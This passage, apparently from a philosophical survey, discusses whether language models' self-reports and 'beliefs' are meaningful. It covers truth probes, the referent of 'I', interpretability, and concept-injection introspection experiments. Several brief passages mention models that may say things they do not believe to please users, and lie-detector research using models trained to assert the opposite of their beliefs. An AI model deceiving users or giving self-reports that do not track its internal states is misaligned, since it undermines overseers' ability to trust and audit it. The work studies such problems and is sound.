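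That denial would be a more serious problem for words about inner states. Suppose a researcher asks a model to invent a word for whatever changes in it as questions get harder, and it starts reporting that its "dimness" is high. No one has used "dimness" this way in writing, so on the library view the reports would have no content of the intended kind. An interpretationist could work out what "dimness" means from when the model uses it and what else the model does at those times. The new word might fit the model's states better than "unsure", which the model learned from descriptions of people.

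### Beliefs and quasi-beliefs

The interpretationist answer works only if ascribing attitudes to models explains what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models have internal states that represent the world, but that it remains open whether models have beliefs. Beliefs have to combine with desires to guide action. Coding agents provide some evidence that this happens in models. They break a task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it. But the user sets the agent's goal, and in many systems each session starts without any memory of earlier ones.

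Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two possible replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and often say things it does not believe. These replies have very different consequences for self-reports. Suppose a model tells one user "I believe this policy is fair" and another "I believe this policy is unfair." Both reports may be true if each session produces a separate agent, but at least one is probably false if a single agent is trying to please both users.

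Chalmers sets aside the question of whether models really have beliefs. He defines having a quasi-belief that p as being "behaviorally interpretable as believing that p (according to an appropriate interpretation scheme)". He defines quasi-desires in the same way and calls the approach quasi-interpretivism. Interpretationists use the same condition to explain what belief is, whereas Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief". So someone who says a model has a quasi-belief is not denying that it has a real one. People have quasi-beliefs too, since others can interpret them as believing things.

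Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour. If a model quasi-believes that a certain answer would be the most helpful, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, we can expect it to give that answer. In reply to worries about instability, Chalmers says a core of consistent behaviour is enough. A model may have many quasi-beliefs about geography, for instance, and none on a subject where its answers keep changing.

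DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism (another name for interpretationism) ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Congdon (2025) raises a similar worry in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* about ELIZA, a 1960s program that used simple rules to turn users' remarks into questions. ELIZA could count as quasi-desiring to know more about its users, yet Congdon feels that it differs from a language model in more than degree.

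Lederman and Mahowald respond to the ELIZA example by saying that a description of ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, more accurately than beliefs and desires do, so an interpretationist need not ascribe attitudes to it. No comparably simple description is available for a modern language model. Whether ELIZA has quasi-desires therefore depends on what makes an interpretation scheme "appropriate". ELIZA has no quasi-desires if the scheme has to do better than simpler explanations, but it may have several if the scheme only has to fit a short conversation.

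DeVita's charge matters most for those who hold that being interpretable as a believer is all there is to believing. Chalmers can largely avoid it because he does not claim that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. But Congdon thinks we must eventually find out whether a model has real beliefs. Whether we need to depends on why we are asking. An engineer who wants to know which file an agent will edit can manage with quasi-beliefs, but someone who wants to know whether frustrating a model's desires would harm it may need to know whether the desires are real.

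### Restricted attribution and make-believe

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether chatbots really hold conversations and offer advice, as they seem to. A cautious interpreter might, for example, ascribe to a chatbot only the aim of making a suitable next move in the conversation, and only beliefs about which moves are suitable. This would explain why a chatbot playing a doctor talks like one, without implying that it has medical beliefs. "I believe you have a cold" would then show only that the chatbot treats this as a suitable thing to say.

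Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that users engage in a kind of make-believe, and can still learn from it about something real. Someone who says that a town is on the heel of Italy relies on the pretence that Italy is a boot, but tells us where the town is. Similarly, users can pretend that a chatbot is a speaker and learn from its outputs much as they would from testimony. For Mallory, the outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful", which is close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's ersatz meaning.

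The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* objects to calling chatbots fictional because they respond to what users write, which a fictional character such as Tolkien's Frodo cannot do for his readers. It therefore calls chatbots virtual entities, which are real in a different way from everyday objects. But a fictionalist can accept that a chatbot responds. If children pretend that a dog is a dragon, the dog still reacts to them, and nobody has to conclude that the dragon is real.

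Fictionalism denies that a chatbot's statements have literal meaning, but an auditor can still test them. Mallory connects the study of chatbots with the study of how we learn from scientific instruments. On this approach, an auditor could treat "80 percent sure" as an instrument reading and check how well it predicts correct answers. The auditor would still have to decide whether the reading should measure how repeatable an answer is or how likely the answer is to be right.

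### Who is "I"?

Even if "I believe the bridge is closed" has its ordinary meaning, its truth depends on what "I" refers to. Congdon lists the candidates that Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware running it, a virtual instance and the thread of a conversation. Chalmers favours the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* supports this view by repeating his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is still one cart even though it may run on several machines around the world.

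The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that a persisting companion in a chat is an illusion. One reply might come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas, with only the text of the conversation connecting them. Users imagine a single companion behind the replies, partly because models respond in humanlike ways that Henry Shevlin calls "anthropomimetic". Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the character exists in the interaction between the user and whichever networks produce the replies, so it can persist when the hardware changes.

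They compare a chat with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from the queen's wish to keep order at court, or equally well from Roberta's beliefs about the queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going. The second explanation also covers moments when Roberta steps out of her role, so the only minds at the table are Roberta's and Callum's.

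Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character is different because the network, unlike Roberta, has no coherent psychology apart from the characters it simulates. The character also isn't just imagined by the user, unlike Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out by making the request, but two castaways who separately tried to predict Wilson's opinions would have no reason to agree.

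This is a good reply to the comparison with Wilson, but the comparison with Roberta depends on how networks work. If one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explained what a network did in every role, as Goldstein and Levinstein think possible, the network would be in Roberta's position. The character would then have no more of a mind than the queen. (Role play also makes it difficult to decide when a false report counts as deception.)

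Whether a model's report about itself is true can depend on what we take "I" to refer to, even when nobody disputes what happened. Suppose a user is planning a holiday and asks a chatbot to play a pushy travel agent, who praises Lisbon at length. The provider then moves the conversation to a newly started copy of the same network. The user asks for the assistant's own advice, and it replies, "I had not considered Lisbon until now." Here, something counts as having considered a city if it has produced text that weighs the city as a destination.

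| What "I" refers to | What happened earlier | Is the report true? |
|---|---|---|
| The network | It discussed Lisbon in many other conversations | No |
| The newly started copy | It had not produced any text | Yes |
| The conversation thread | It includes the travel agent's speech | No |
| The assistant character in this conversation | Only the travel agent had discussed Lisbon | Yes |

A model's self-reports may need different referents for "I", even within one reply. "My training data ends in June" fits the network, "I mentioned Porto earlier" fits the thread, and "I try not to flatter people" fits the character. People use "I" with similar flexibility when they say "I'm parked outside" about a car. An interpretationist could therefore choose whichever referent makes the best sense of each sentence. This would be too generous for an auditor, since a report that is false of the assistant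 may be true of something else. An auditor looking for errors should decide what "I" refers to before checking the facts.

### When a model says "I believe p"

Suppose a model that plans delivery routes outputs "I believe the bridge is closed". The positions imply different things about this sentence, even if everyone agrees on what "I" refers to.

| Position | What it implies about the sentence |
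|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | It has no literal meaning, so it is neither true nor false |
| Mallory's fictionalism | It states a belief only within a pretence |
| Stone and Stojnić | It has its ordinary English meaning, whether or not the model has a mind |
| The library view | Its words can have derivative meaning, but the model has no belief for it to report |
| Interpretationism | It is true if the best interpretation of the model includes this belief |
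| Goldstein and Levinstein | It may be true, but only if the model is suitably disposed to act on what it represents |
| Chalmers's quasi-interpretivism | The model may have the quasi-belief, and whether it has a real belief is a further question |
| Restricted attribution | It is a move in a conversation, and the model need not have any belief about the bridge |

Chalmers's definition also applies to beliefs about beliefs. If we can interpret the model as believing that it believes the bridge is closed, it has a quasi-belief about its own quasi-belief. But this does not make its report true. Suppose that whenever someone asks, the model says it believes the bridge is closed and predicts that it will send lorries through the tunnel. It then sends every lorry over the bridge. The best interpretation may be that it believes the bridge is open and is wrong about what it believes.

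If the model sent the lorries through the tunnel, it would probably have both quasi-beliefs. "I believe the bridge is closed" would then be true if we read "believe" as "quasi-believe". The sentence would still be literally false if quasi-beliefs of this kind were not real beliefs.

Even a true report might not depend on the state it describes. The model might choose its routes from live traffic data but base its statements about the bridge on a notice in its prompt. Its routes and statements would agree while the bridge was closed. When the bridge reopened, the model would start sending lorries over it, but until someone removed the notice, it would still say that it believed the bridge was closed. A quasi-belief about a quasi-belief is therefore enough for a self-report in a thin sense, but an auditor who wants to rely on the report also needs to know what produces it.

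This test is harder to apply to a chatbot that only talks, because its report is part of the evidence for what it quasi-believes. An interpreter can give more weight to other things the chatbot says, such as the directions it gives to someone who never asks about the bridge. But those directions could come from the same notice in the prompt, and the conversation alone may not show whether they do.

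## Looking inside models for beliefs, from 2022

A chatbot's activations might show whether it believes that a bridge is closed, even if a conversation with it cannot. Quine's linguist had no such evidence, so activations might remove some of the indeterminacy Quine described. Since 2022, researchers have examined activations for signs of belief, mostly by looking for an internal state that separates true statements from false ones.

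### Training and testing a truth probe

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the sentence that produced them is true. To train one, researchers collect statements they can safely label, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model and copy the activations from one layer at the end of the sentence, where the network can draw on every earlier word. The probe never receives the sentence itself. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum s into a number between 0 and 1:

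$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

With only two activations, 2 and −1, and weights of 1 and 0.5, the sum would be 1.5 and p would be about 0.82. Training adjusts the weights until p is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The trained weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction.

A probe might learn only facts about one subject, so researchers usually test it on a subject that was absent from training. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, trained small neural networks as probes on five of them and tested the probes on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b and then tried statements containing "not". These are their results for the fourth-last layer.

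| Subject | Plain statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Companies | 77% | 46% | 63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. When the training data contained no negations, five of the six results across the three layers tested were worse than that.

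Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a property that correlates with truth in the training set, such as being true and containing no negation. Researchers can rule out that property by adding negated sentences. Properties such as "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community" are harder to rule out, because a training set needs statements whose labels nobody disputes, and such statements tend to have these properties too.

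Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to do without labels. They gave the probe pairs of opposite statements, and for each pair they penalised it by

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

where p⁺ is its output for the plain statement and p⁻ its output for the negated one. The first term is small if the outputs add up to 1, and the second if one of them is close to 0. But a probe can satisfy both by answering 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this in the last layer, averaging 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and they classified only 55 percent correctly. Even a better method of this kind would let some rivals through. People who accept a statement mostly reject its negation, so "widely believed" would satisfy the two conditions nearly as well as "true".

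### Why negation reversed the answers

Accuracy of 37 percent is odd, because a probe that had found nothing relevant would score about 50. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation. They approximated the activations for a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here μ is the average for the subject, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and this p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

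For plain statements, true and false differ along t_G + t_P, and for negated statements they differ along t_G − t_P. Suppose a probe trained only on plain statements learns the first of these directions. How well it separates negated statements then depends on the dot product of the two:

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works on negated statements. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Bürger and colleagues recovered both directions by training on plain and negated statements together. They found the same two-dimensional structure in several models, and the first version of their paper reported 94 percent accuracy on simple statements.

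That finding now appears to depend on the layer examined. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. As the formula implies, a probe trained on plain statements about cities got negated ones almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 and classified them well from the middle layers on. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is an intermediate stage in the network's computation of whether a sentence is true.

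This doesn't fully explain the earlier failures, since Levinstein and Herrmann had used some of the last layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. If so, an older model may never have formed a direction that separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not".

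Poulis and colleagues' results have other limits. They scored probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, though a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic did much worse on two-step problems. When the model was asked whether a statement was correct, instead of just being shown it, the direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the original one in some layers. All four models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

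*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of a sentence. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's probes, trained on number comparisons, were 97 percent accurate on Spanish translations. The wording classifier was 49 percent accurate, so the probes had detected something beyond wording. When probes were trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", however, their accuracy was 7 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model. Truth directions seem to be real patterns in Dennett's sense, but each covers a limited range of sentences.

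### Four conditions for a belief

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model believes anything. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle does not believe them or buy shares based on them.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore sets four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

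| Condition | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on matters the model should know about | Many rivals coincide with truth on such matters |
| Coherence | They are roughly consistent, survive rewording, and extend to sentences built with "and" and "not" | "Believed by most Westerners" can be coherent too |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects | Truth directions shift between kinds of sentence |
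| Use | The model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Nobody has a full account of how the model works |

Herrmann and Levinstein compare their accuracy standard with Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter of a foreign language starts with sentences about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy, and a researcher likewise starts with settled facts. They admit that Lewis's version of charity, on which an interpreter attributes the beliefs a subject ought to have given its history, is more appealing in principle, since a model trained on false text could reasonably believe false things. They use truth as the standard because it is easier to test.

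To test whether a model uses an internal state, a researcher can change the state and watch the output. Suppose a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. If pushing its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it choose the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. The result is harder to interpret when nobody knows the model's aims, because true beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker, but the two will say different things.

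A model can fail to use information that probes read from it very accurately. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models, which had only been pretrained, and in their posttrained versions. In every model, probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered questions about those statements poorly, and posttraining fixed their answers. Laubrock swapped activations between versions of a model and found that, from the middle layers on, the fix lay in the activations for the words after the statement, where the model works out its answer. Posttraining had mostly changed how the model read out information it already had.

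Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition suggests that these base models contained the information but did not use it as a belief, at least when answering questions. One could also say that the models believed the statements and failed to say so, but that is a less cautious description. Laubrock also found a case similar to the uncle example. When asked whether a person or an AI had written a text, models often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written, although probes separated the two kinds well.

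Uniformity differs from the other conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it ensures that the state is useful to whoever is interpreting the model. Whether a state satisfies it depends on the methods available, so a scattered set of states might fail today and pass once someone finds a rule for locating them, even if the model has not changed. A realist would say that we had discovered a belief that was already there, while on Herrmann and Levinstein's account it would have become more helpful to call the states a belief.

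### Black and white, or mine and yours

Researchers have made more progress with a simpler system. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. The network received only lists of moves, but Chalmers describes how probes could decode whether a given square, such as e4, held a black disc. When the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black disc to that for a white one, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

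Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that the results depend heavily on how researchers label the squares. Li's team had used complicated, non-linear probes to detect whether discs were black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simple linear probe worked well if they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

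Simple arithmetic shows why the labels matter. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be +1 when the disc on e4 belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour is then t × m, where +1 means black and −1 means white.

| To move | Owner of the disc | t | m | Colour (t × m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | Black (+1) |
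| Black | Opponent | +1 | −1 | White (−1) |
| White | Player to move | −1 | +1 | White (−1) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black (+1) |

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of t and m equals their product. So if the network stores ownership, a linear probe will find it easily but do badly at finding colour. A more complicated probe can combine the two values and find either.

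Here internal evidence distinguishes between the two descriptions. Watching the network play could not, because both imply the same legal moves. Changing the activations on a single turn would not help either, because turning a black disc white also changes its owner. But a researcher can add the same vector on both players' turns. If the vector stands for ownership, the network will treat the disc as black when Black is to move and as white when White is.

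It is less clear whether such a network also represents colour. It has all the information, but spread over two values, which raises the question Mace and Roskies pressed against Egan, whether a pair of values counts as one vehicle. A researcher who looked only for black and white could have got a respectable result from a complicated probe without ever thinking of ownership. Someone who probes only for "true" may likewise be missing a better label.

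### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to go beyond single facts and explain a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He calls this propositional interpretability. Finding concepts isn't enough, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either could be a goal, a prediction or a supposition.

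Chalmers's long-term goal is a thought-logging system that would list another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Lewis had suggested a similar format for Karl, listing what he believes or desires, to what degree and when. Chalmers presents thought logging as a new form of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter started from behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts. A thought logger would start from the computational facts (the network's structure, weights, activations and history) and relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis's exercise was imaginary because nobody could know enough about Karl's brain, but researchers can know nearly all of these facts about a network.

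Present methods are far from that goal. A probe usually tests one proposition at a time and must be trained on statements already known to be true or false, and there is no obvious equivalent for goals. Another method edits a fact by retraining the layer that matters most for it. After researchers changed the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome in one model, its advice for seeing the tower was to fly to Rome, which looks like the effect of a changed belief. But the model did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, this inconsistency is a marked failure of coherence.

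Even with better tools, we would still need a theory of content. A logger needs a rule for what makes a state a belief that p before it can turn activations into log entries, and Chalmers accepts that no complete theory of this kind exists. He hopes work on AI will help produce one. Until then, two loggers with different rules could produce different logs of the same network, and knowing all the activations would not be enough to tell which was right.

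### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes alone could identify a model's beliefs. They draw on Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action. During a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptances guide behaviour, occur across many topics and have to be fairly consistent, so a state could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still be an acceptance. Beliefs, however, respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while acceptances vary with what is at stake.

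If a delivery model says "I believe the bridge is closed", Friedman and Duede would want to see what it does in other circumstances. Suppose that, on the same evidence, it avoids the bridge when a detour adds little time but tries it when a delivery is urgent. That might be acceptance rather than belief, though a driver with a firm but less than certain belief could do the same. An interpreter would have to compare many such choices. Friedman and Duede propose varying the prompt, the tools the model can use, its training and how much of the conversation it can use. They do not reject internal evidence. A researcher could run a probe while changing the stakes, and it would be informative if the reading stayed constant while the behaviour changed.

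They raise the same doubt about "true" and "widely believed by experts". A test set full of popular misconceptions, which are widely believed but false, can separate truth from public opinion. It doesn't work nearly as well for expert opinion, because the researchers who label the statements rely on experts, so where the experts are wrong, the labels will usually be wrong too.

Inferring a model's beliefs from its behaviour is also difficult, most clearly in research on lying. *Did you lie?* argues that a fair test of a lie detector needs a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says, and finds that most models trained for such tests do not meet this standard. The researchers trained 13 new models and used the models' written reasoning as part of the evidence for what they believed. But that reasoning is also text the model produced, so it needs interpreting too. Smith and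 Chughtai (2025) think that claims about a current model's beliefs are difficult to establish at best and may be underdetermined.

### More than one circuit

Researchers try to work out the whole mechanism by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce some behaviour, and then explaining what each piece does. This may not avoid the disputes above, because a network can contain several such circuits.

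A hypothetical model hedges when a topic is rare or a question is vague. Unit R is active for rare topics, V for vague questions, and E for either, and the model hedges if any of the three is active. Of the seven ways to keep at least one unit and delete the rest, five leave the hedging unchanged. In two of those five, E alone and R with V, deleting any remaining unit would change the hedging. A researcher who found E alone would report a single state of doubt behind the words "I am not sure", while one who found R with V would report two separate triggers and no general state of doubt.

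Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem systematically in 2025. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are only 0 or 1, so that they could list all the candidate explanations. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations, much as Shagrir's gate can compute OR or AND. When they instead searched the network for candidate algorithms, more than one fitted, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network.

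In the hedging example, the network itself is fully known, and a full description would include all three units. The explanations compete because each leaves something out. The working model would still hedge if E were deleted, or if R and V were deleted instead, so there may be no better answer to which is responsible than that E alone is enough and so are R and V together. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers should not expect one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. On their view, a good division helps people to understand, predict and change what the network does, and different aims may call for different divisions.

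This pluralism is reasonable for most engineering, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know whether "I am not sure" reports a state of doubt. One practical solution is to look at what else the units do. If E also makes the model check its work, but R and V do not, that is a good reason to prefer the first explanation.

### Models that put activations into words

Some researchers have trained language models to do the interpreting. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary English as input, and answers in words. During training, the developers know which text produced the activations, so they can ask what the text was about and grade the answer. After training, they can ask about things the text does not mention, such as a habit the other model picked up from extra training. Activation oracles are the closest thing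 so far to a thought logger that answers queries.

When an oracle correctly names a hidden habit, it discovers something its user did not know, but the words it uses come from its own training. If its developers marked "the model is unsure" as correct whenever the other model went on to give a wrong answer, the oracle will use "unsure" for whatever precedes wrong answers. Different marking could have taught it to say "the topic is unfamiliar" in many of the same cases. The oracle is in a similar position to Quine's linguist, except that it has far better evidence and its developers have partly written its translation manual.

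A fluent oracle can also guess. Given activations from a conversation about a difficult exam, it might answer that the model is unsure only because the topic makes that likely. Researchers can check for this by running the model twice on the same text, altering one of the runs, and seeing whether the oracle's answer changes. Chalmers notes a related weakness in a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers split the activations into millions of features. Just under half seemed to have a clear meaning, but Claude itself interpreted them. A feature labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to other bridges, so the label was partly a choice.

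### What the direction is about

Suppose researchers find that a direction separates true from false statements in every subject they try, and that altering it changes the model's answers and plans. A realist would take this as good evidence of a representation and ask what its function is. In pretraining, the direction could have helped the network predict what people write, and people write what they believe, so its function may have been to track what a writer would assert rather than what is true. If posttraining then rewarded correct answers, the function may have shifted. Realists have a definite question to investigate, and the Othello case shows that such questions sometimes have answers, but they have to decide which part of training counts.

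Interpretationists disagree about how much the discovery matters. Lewis could use the direction to reject schemes that fit only the model's words, while Davidson would not let it decide between two schemes that fit the model's speech equally well. Both would want the scheme to account for how the model behaves when the stakes and evidence change, as Friedman and Duede recommend. If "true" and "accepted by experts" still fit equally well, an interpretationist would conclude that the model's belief is indeterminate between them, whereas a realist would keep looking for a fact that settles it.

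A deflationist like Egan would accept every measurement and treat "the model represents truth" as a gloss on them. That gloss suits a developer who wants to catch errors on settled questions. For someone asking the model about a disputed medical claim, "the model represents what experts accept" would be safer, because the user would then know that the model may repeat the experts' mistakes. Either way, if the model says "I believe this drug is safe" and the probe's reading is low, the mismatch alone does not show that the report is false. The probe may be measuring what experts accept, while the report is about what the model would rely on.

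## Experiments on what self-reports track, from 2024

A model's statements about its confidence may be unrelated to the state of apparent confidence that a probe finds inside it. Since 2024, researchers have tested the connection by changing a model's activations and checking whether its self-reports change too. These experiments test grounding, the causal dependence of a report on the state it describes. Others test specificity, the degree to which a report follows the state it names more closely than other states. So far, models have passed tests of grounding more often than those of specificity.

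### Reports with the right cause

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and that state or mechanism causally contributes to the report. They applied this definition to two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and, when describing its writing process, mentioned reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no means of reading aloud and was most likely imitating how people describe writing poems. In the second, they asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens, was high or low. At a low setting, it correctly answered "relatively low", citing the consistency and focus of its recent replies. At a high setting, its answer was rambling and inaccurate. Comșa and Shanahan counted the correct answer as a minimal case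 of introspection because the temperature had shaped the text from which Gemini inferred the setting.

Siyuan Song and colleagues objected to the example because anyone else who read that text could have worked it out. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Song's group requires privileged access, meaning that a model introspects only if it reports on itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

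Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already found some evidence of privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own answers in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did. But when Song's group asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. Singh and colleagues point out that even the positive result has a modest explanation. A model asked what it would say can run much the same computation it would use to say it, which gives it an advantage over outsiders without representing its own states.

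### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four criteria that a report must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true of the model's internal state | The model claims knowledge that it lacks |
| Grounding | If the state were different, the description would change accordingly | The model calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to |
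| Internality | The state affects the description inside the network, without going through text the model has written | A model that keeps returning to one subject notices this from its own sentences |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before or while reporting it | Stimulated neurons push the model to say "love", so it ends "I am thinking about" with that word |

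Gemini's report of its temperature fails the internality criterion. Unlike the others, the last criterion requires one state in the model to represent another. A researcher cannot test for that without some view about what makes a state represent anything. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion.

The experiments use a technique called concept injection. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. If there were only two activations, with values of 5 and 1 for bread and both averaging 2 for other words, the vector would be (3, −1), and Lindsey would add (6, −2) at strength 2. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while it read the question and replied. To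 succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something before mentioning the word, and then name the right concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, neither claimed to detect one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions more often, so a general bias towards agreement does not explain the result.

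Most trials still failed. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the prompt didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection. Lindsey warns that colourful details in the successful replies, such as a thought seeming "overly intense", may be invented.

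Lindsey also tested reports of intention by putting the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asking whether the model had meant it. The model usually said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had earlier injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. So a statement such as "I meant to say that" can depend on earlier activations and not only on the transcript. This dependence can also make the statement false, as it did here, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

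### Detecting a change or detecting anything odd

In these trials, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same occasions, so a model's "yes" could mean either. To separate these meanings, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a test like Lindsey's, often labelled the new trials as injections. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

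Whether those answers were errors depends on what they meant. If "I detect an injected thought" has its ordinary English meaning, it was false when the prompt had caused the oddity. If an interpreter takes it as the model's phrase for "something is unusual", it may have been true. Experiments can distinguish these two readings, unlike the permuted schemes, and the results favour the broader one as a description of what the models were tracking.

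Singh and colleagues think that even a perfect score would not establish introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever they exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be reliable and have the right cause, but in their view the rule would not monitor the state as such, because an output can vary with a state without being about it. A realist who ties content to function could still say that the output was about alterations if training had selected the rule for detecting them, much as a state in a frog's brain might be about flies.

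Appealing to function doesn't help much in interpreting Lindsey's results, however. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how a model comes to report an injected concept. Some features promote a default answer of "No", and an injected concept activates earlier features that suppress them. The circuit was missing before posttraining and appeared when developers trained the model on preferences between replies. Ordinary training presumably includes no injected vectors, so it can't have selected the circuit for detecting them. If the circuit has a function, it must concern something that did occur in training, perhaps anything that seems out of place.

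### Which of ten words?

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could locate a change, which requires more than detecting that one occurred. They showed models ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The text was the same each time. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". The researchers scored only its first token, so it could not infer the answer from an earlier reply.

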